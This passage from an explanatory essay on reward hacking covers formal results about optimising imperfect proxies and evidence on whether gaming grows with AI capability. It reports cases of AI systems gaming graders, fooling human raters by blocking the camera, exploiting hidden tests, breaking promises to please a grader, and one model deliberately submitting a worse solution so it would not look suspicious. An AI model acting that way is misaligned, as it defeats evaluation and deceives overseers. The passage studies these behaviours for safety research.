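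The decline can begin well before the limit. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study the same question for a search that draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. They assume the true value has an upper limit. As N grows, the expected result approaches the maximum with normal errors, levels off below it with Laplace errors, and returns to the average with heavy-tailed errors, as in the three columns above. In the heavy-tailed case, there is a best number of candidates to try, if selection helps at all.

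A small test may not reveal this. Gui and colleagues show that a fault affecting only the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until the number of candidates, N, approaches 1/δ. If one candidate in 100,000 has a falsely high score, an engineer who picks the best of 100 will rarely see it. Thompson's run, by comparison, produced about a quarter of a million circuits. Evolution can also find rare exploits sooner than random sampling, because it breeds new candidates from those that already score well.

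*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that choosing from a limited number of candidates avoids the most severe failures for a class of distributions that includes some heavy tails but not power laws.

### When bad candidates have the largest errors

In most of the exploits described so far, the proxy's error depended on the true value. The do-nothing kernel got an enormous speed-up because it did nothing, and Krcah's toppling pole got a high score because its foot swung up as it fell.

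Dependence between errors and true values can be harmful even when the errors are normally distributed. Suppose good candidates have a true value of 2 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, while equally common bad candidates have a true value of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. At a score of 4, the odds are two to one that the candidate is good. At a score of 6, they are about 17 to one that it is bad, and the expected true value is 0.11, below the average of 1 for all candidates. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors vary most among the worst candidates, choosing the highest scorer from a large number can give a worse result than choosing at random.

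Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is lowest. As the score rises, the expected true value falls to its minimum. It falls faster if the error has a lighter tail, so heavy tails are not always worse than light ones.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks that score a language model's responses in place of a person. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, with no clear sign of heavy tails. But other researchers had found that true performance can fall when a system optimises such scores strongly, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the error in a score depends on the response's true value. When Gui and colleagues tested learned scores on tasks with checkable answers, failures at the highest scores were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation.

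### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. One of their examples is a website that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of their four values can't add up to more than 100. The robot's objective includes only revenue and engagement.

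Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the robot shifts resources, the total rises to 20 when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1 when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and the others drop to 0. The robot's objective rises the whole way, from 6 to 14.1, so it doesn't show when the total starts to fall.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit:

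- The person always prefers more of every attribute, and every attribute uses up the same limited resources.
- Moving too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns in every attribute, with some technical conditions, are enough for this.
- The robot pushes its objective to the highest possible value, or increases it without limit.
- At least one attribute that the objective omits can fall far enough to do serious harm.

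Under these conditions, *every* incomplete objective eventually makes the person worse off, with no limit to the loss. In the website example the loss is limited, because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. The robot can keep the omitted attributes constant, or the person can revise the objective as circumstances change, provided that the robot moves slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. Ofria revised his test in this way each time his digital organisms got around it.

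The theorem depends on a trade-off, and only some of the cases clearly have one. The trade-off in Waterbirds is modest. Ordinary training had higher average accuracy than group DRO but did far worse on the worst group. The tone discriminator shows no such conflict, since another circuit in the same population worked almost perfectly elsewhere on the chip, even though nobody had asked for one that did.

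Wang and Huang (2026) reach a less drastic conclusion in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their five assumptions include limited resources and a test that can't cover every aspect of quality. They prove that, under these assumptions, an optimised system will put too little effort into whatever the test leaves out. They call this a structural feature, not "a correctable bug". That may be right about incomplete tests in general, but designers have repeatedly corrected particular gaps.

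### Proxies that can't be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy and the true reward hackable if there are two ways of behaving that they rank in opposite orders. If J₁ is the expected true reward and J₂ the expected proxy reward, this means that for some behaviours π and π′

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

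Their example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean:

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom together to the kitchen alone |

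Leaving out the kitchen is harmless in the first row, because one omitted room can never outweigh a room the proxy includes. This changes if the robot can act at random. If it cleans the attic with 10% probability and otherwise does nothing, its proxy and true rewards are both 0.1. This has a higher proxy reward than always cleaning the kitchen, which has a proxy reward of 0 but a true reward of 1.

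Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose the system's possible behaviours include every small adjustment to some set of action probabilities. Then any proxy that isn't constant can be hacked unless it ranks all the behaviours exactly as the true reward does. This remains true when considering only behaviours that are nearly optimal, or only those nearly free of randomness. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

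If the set of behaviours is finite, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the exact condition for this. The proof relies on how often each behaviour visits each situation and takes each action there. If these frequencies all lie on a single line, every reward that isn't constant ranks the behaviours in one order or its reverse, so no useful proxy has an ordering between the two.

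The definition is strict, and Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy may never lead to an actual hack. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if it gives no credit for solving climate change, but no robot will discover how to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining hacking by its results. Hacking occurs when a proxy is correlated with the true reward under some baseline behaviour, but optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the baseline. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. The 2024 definition would exclude some famous cases, such as the creature that falls over, because it walks no worse than the random creatures of the first generation, most of which presumably couldn't walk either.

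### Errors in the simulator and the cost of a safe objective

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result from faulty rewards to faulty simulators. Under similar assumptions, any simulator whose ranking of behaviours differs from the real one will make some behaviour look better than another that is actually superior, unless all behaviours have the same value either in the simulator or in reality. Unlike with faulty rewards, restricting the behaviours to a finite set is not guaranteed to avoid this problem.

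The paper also calculates how far ahead a system can safely plan. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, let δ be the largest difference between the simulator's probabilities and the real ones, and let ε be the largest misranking the designer will tolerate. The safe horizon, in steps, is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1, a δ of 1% allows planning 11 steps ahead, and a δ of 0.01% allows 101. A simulator a hundred times as accurate therefore allows planning only about nine times as far ahead.

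This formula would not have helped Sims, because his simulator calculated a single next position. If that position was even slightly wrong, the simulator gave zero probability to what would really happen, so δ equals 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε steps.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer must supply to make an objective safe for a very capable system. For objectives that judge only outcomes, their lower bound is

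information ≥ (1 / p) · D

where p is the chance that the system can bring about even the most attainable outcome, averaged over possible environments, and D is larger when arbitrary objectives tend to lead to worse results. If p is one in a million and D is 2.3 bits, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. That is less than many photographs, so the bound becomes prohibitive only with much more extreme numbers. Marklund and colleagues think such numbers are realistic in complex environments.

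The theorem also assumes that the designer can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. A second version relaxes this assumption for groups of similar outcomes, but the groups must still be independent of one another. According to the paper, most known reward hacking is benign, and designers can usually patch a particular failure once they identify it.

### Cases outside the theorems

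Skalse and colleagues open their paper with the evolved radio, but their theorems don't strictly apply to it, because they require a finite number of situations and a circuit's voltages vary continuously. The theorems don't strictly apply to Sims's creatures for the same reason. The additive model, in which a score is the true value plus an error, fits both cases better, as long as the error can depend on the true value.

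The pneumonia detector raises a different problem because its true value isn't a single number. It worked better at some hospitals than at others. We could treat accuracy at other hospitals as an omitted attribute, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem then requires a trade-off between that and accuracy at the original hospitals. Zech and colleagues' experiment showed this trade-off when pneumonia rates differed sharply between the two hospital systems, but not when the rates were equal.

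The theorems about optimisation don't cover the selling program, because it had no objective. They are even less relevant to Knight's forgotten function and Citigroup's typing error. The traders that learned their strategies did optimise, but most of these theorems concern a single system with a fixed true objective. Each trader's profit depended on what the others had learned, and the public's loss came from their combined behaviour.

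## Whether these cases are evidence about more capable AI

The theorems describe what happens when a search optimizes a faulty score far enough, but whether more capable real systems reach that point more often is an empirical question. Writers on AI risk have cited the evolved circuits and the Flash Crash in debates about this question for more than a decade.

### How the cases entered the debate about AI risk

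*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), an influential book about machines far more intelligent than people, uses three of the best-known cases. It describes the Flash Crash in chapter 1, and the tone discriminator and the evolved radio in chapter 10.

Bostrom draws three lessons from the 2010 flash crash. First, simple programs can interact in complicated ways. Second, a program will keep following a sensible instruction after the assumption behind it fails, in this case the assumption that trading volume indicates liquidity. Third, an automatic safeguard helped to end the crash, which moved too fast for people to respond. Bostrom presents the feedback between volume and selling as fact, although the exchange had disputed the regulators' account since 2010. He also calls the story a digression, because the programs were not very intelligent and the threat they created was "fundamentally different"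 from that of superintelligence. Citing him for the view that the crash was a small preview of rogue AI therefore overstates his claim.

Bostrom relies more on the circuits. Some people had proposed building advanced AI as a tool that "simply does what it is programmed to do". Bostrom replies that programmers increasingly specify only what counts as success and leave the machine to search for a way to achieve it. A powerful search may then find a solution they never intended, and he gives the evolved circuits as examples. He adds that the searches of the time were harmless because they were too weak to find a dangerous plan. The circuits illustrate how a search can go wrong, but his case for catastrophe also depends on claims about what a much stronger search could find.

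His accounts of the experiments contain some errors. He writes that the radio amplified the computers' signals "to produce the desired oscillating output", but Bird and Layzell saw a weak output with a fluctuating frequency. He also writes that evolved circuits "sensed" whether an oscilloscope or a soldering iron was connected, but the oscilloscope was a working part of one circuit, and unplugging the iron merely disturbed some other circuits. These errors make the circuits seem more sophisticated than they were, but his main point still holds, because the searches did use parts of the laboratory that nobody had considered.

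*Superintelligence Now!*, a later magazine essay from How We Get To Next, goes further. It describes the radio's output as a "reliable sine wave", then imagines an AI that turns the whole planet into an oscillator because somebody worded its objective carelessly. It also says that evolutionary algorithms will probably be needed to build superintelligence. Today's leading systems are language models, which developers train mainly by adjusting parameters, so they resemble Layzell's experiment less than the essay suggests.

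### The argument in steps

The reasoning from narrow systems to more capable ones has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Specifications leave out things that matter to the designers.
2. A stronger search finds more of the behaviours that score well because of what was left out.
3. More capable AI systems search more strongly.
4. So gaming grows with capability, unless something else changes.

Krakovna and colleagues make a similar argument about reinforcement learning. A very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and stays closer to what the designers wanted. So specifying tasks correctly becomes more important as algorithms improve.

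Nearly all the cases support the claim that specifications leave things out. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash and the two booksellers' pricing rules are good examples, but neither involved a search for solutions, so they are no evidence that stronger search leads to more gaming.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a search can exploit an omission. A common objection is that people collected these examples because they were striking. That is a serious problem for any claim about a trend, because the collections don't record how often scores worked as planned. To measure a trend, researchers have to give systems of different strength the same task and count how often each one games it.

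### Whether stronger search finds more exploits

Sims's creatures show that a stronger search can also lead away from an exploit. A rigid creature two metres tall that falls over averages about 10 centimetres per second over its ten-second life. A slow walker moving at half a metre per second scores five times as much. A search good enough to find walking would have selected walkers over creatures that fall, unless the simulator allowed bodies more than ten metres tall.

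His swimmers, by contrast, gained energy from arithmetical errors by twitching their body parts, and a better search would probably have found ways to gain even more. Stronger search finds higher-scoring solutions, so it should increase gaming where the best exploit scores higher than the intended behaviour, and reduce it where the intended behaviour scores higher but is hard to find.

For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), researchers built nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments, trained agents on them, and measured the agents by the true reward. Some of the faulty rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured the right concept in a different way or over too small an area. The researchers also varied the agents' capability, for example by using larger networks or training for longer.

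More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In one environment, an agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed across all cars. Agents with smaller networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped the car before the highway, because merging would have slowed the many cars already there.

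Suppose 19 cars are driving at 100 km/h and a twentieth is waiting to merge. If the twentieth stays stopped, its driver never gets home, but the average speed is 95 km/h. If it merges and all twenty slow to 90 km/h, the average is 90, so stopping the car gives the higher score.

In some environments, behaviour stayed acceptable as the networks grew, and then the true reward fell sharply. A designer who tested only a smaller network could have missed the problem. However, the researchers chose the faults themselves, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how many real objectives have similar faults.

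The kernel study from March 2026 suggests the same for language models, since its reviewing model flagged more of GPT-5.2's attempts than of the smaller GPT-5-mini's. But a model that writes more working kernels overall also has more chances to write one that games the test.

Capability is also more than the number of candidates a system tries. Thompson's algorithm had no information about how its circuits worked, whereas a language model can read the test code and find a weakness on its first attempt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests.

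### Whether patches are enough

Designers fixed most of the famous exploits with a simple change, including the one in which Sims's creatures fell over. This is good evidence that they can fix faulty scores in a laboratory, where they can inspect the behaviour and easily start again.

Krakovna and colleagues reply that designers are likely to make more wrong assumptions as tasks become more complex, so the underlying problem is not the individual bug. A patch corrects only the assumption that somebody has found. Ofria, for example, needed three attempts to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster.

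A repair also requires someone to notice the problem. In one experiment, people judged from video whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and their judgments served as the training signal. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the people who were supposed to catch such exploits into thinking it had grasped the object.

Krcah and Feldt became suspicious because their scores were too good. Unusually high scores may be a less reliable warning with more capable systems. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic documented one of its Claude Mythos models gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitting a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

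A system that acts outside a simulator may also be able to change its own objective, because the objective is stored in a computer or in people's heads. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering. For example, a program that recommends routes and is scored on user satisfaction could raise its score by giving good directions or by nudging users towards destinations that are easier to reach.

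None of this makes patching useless. If designers close loopholes faster than their systems find new ones, gaming will fall even as capability rises.

### Understanding a request and acting on it

The most important difference between the older cases and current AI is that a language model has a good representation of what people usually mean, while evolution had no representation of what Sims meant by walking. A model asked to repair a sorting program has plenty of information indicating that an empty list would be useless to the user. This difference could make many of the old exploits rare.

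But a model can represent what a user wants and still do something else. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied this in o3, an OpenAI language model. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Evolved creatures could not do this, but the paper cites the pneumonia detector as an earlier example of a system that gave right answers for the wrong reasons.

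Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

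The researchers did this with an early and a late checkpoint, which are saved copies of o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning:

| Checkpoint | Promise broken, if the grader is said to reward completion | Promise broken, if the grader is said to reward honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late checkpoint's written reasoning often made the choice explicit, so misunderstanding the developers' wishes can't explain the result.

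A second experiment makes it less likely that the late checkpoint had simply learned the documents better. Its documents concerned harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Better learning should also have affected the results when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, but those results changed comparatively little during training.

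These checkpoints came from a training run without safety training, so they are not the o3 that the public used. The trend also varied between tasks. A course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. It did not find the effect. One small replication cannot settle whether o3 is unusual or the method is sensitive to details, but it counts against treating the rise as a general law of training.

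The test may become harder to use if models recognize it. Højmark and colleagues include a transcript in which GPT-5.5 treats the conflict between user and grader as a test and submits the code that users prefer. A model could make that choice out of loyalty to the user or because it expects an evaluator to reward it.

### Why varied training may matter

An exploit in a narrow system usually works on only one task. Falling over raised a creature's speed score in Sims's simulator, but the same trick would not have helped a system repair a sorting program. A system trained on thousands of tasks can learn a strategy that works on most of them, such as finding out what the test checks.

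Højmark and colleagues found some evidence of such spread. They compared an ordinary copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with one trained to cheat on tests. When they measured coding style, the ordinary copy shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating-trained copy by 86.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, explains mathematically why traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to prevail over other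 strategies.

A still simpler model shows how this could happen. Suppose training consists of 1,000 sessions, divided equally among several tasks. In each session, every strategy that would score well gains 1% in weight. Each task has a habit that works only on that task. A general strategy works on all of them, but it starts with a thousandth of the weight of any one habit.

**Illustration with invented numbers**

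| Number of tasks | Sessions that strengthen each habit | Final weight of the general strategy, relative to one habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 100 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 19 |

Every row has the same total amount of training. With one task, the general strategy stays rare because it grows at the same rate as the habit. With ten tasks, it becomes far more common than the habit.

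The calculation also applies to a desirable general strategy, such as working out what the user wants and doing it. If graders always rewarded what users want, this strategy and pleasing the grader would score the same, and training would favour neither. Whenever a grader makes a mistake, pleasing the grader scores higher. Variety therefore does not by itself make a model reward-seeking, but it may increase the damage from grading errors.

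This mechanism could not have appeared in Sims's or Layzell's experiments because each search had a single task, so their results are weak evidence for or against it.

### Gaming rates in current models

Comparisons between generations of models are mixed. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. But when Anthropic released two Claude 4 models in May 2025, it said they were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. The newer models were also more capable, so gaming does not have to rise with every generation.

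Both figures depend on what the testers could detect. A lower rate may mean that a model games less or that its exploits have become harder to detect, while a higher rate may partly reflect better detection. The two results also come from different tests, so they can't be treated as a trend.

Developers can also try to train for the behaviour they want. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. After this training, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, did better on subjects the training had not covered and on separate alignment tests. The effect was much weaker in other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Higher scores on such tests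 are encouraging, but a reward-seeking model could also get them.
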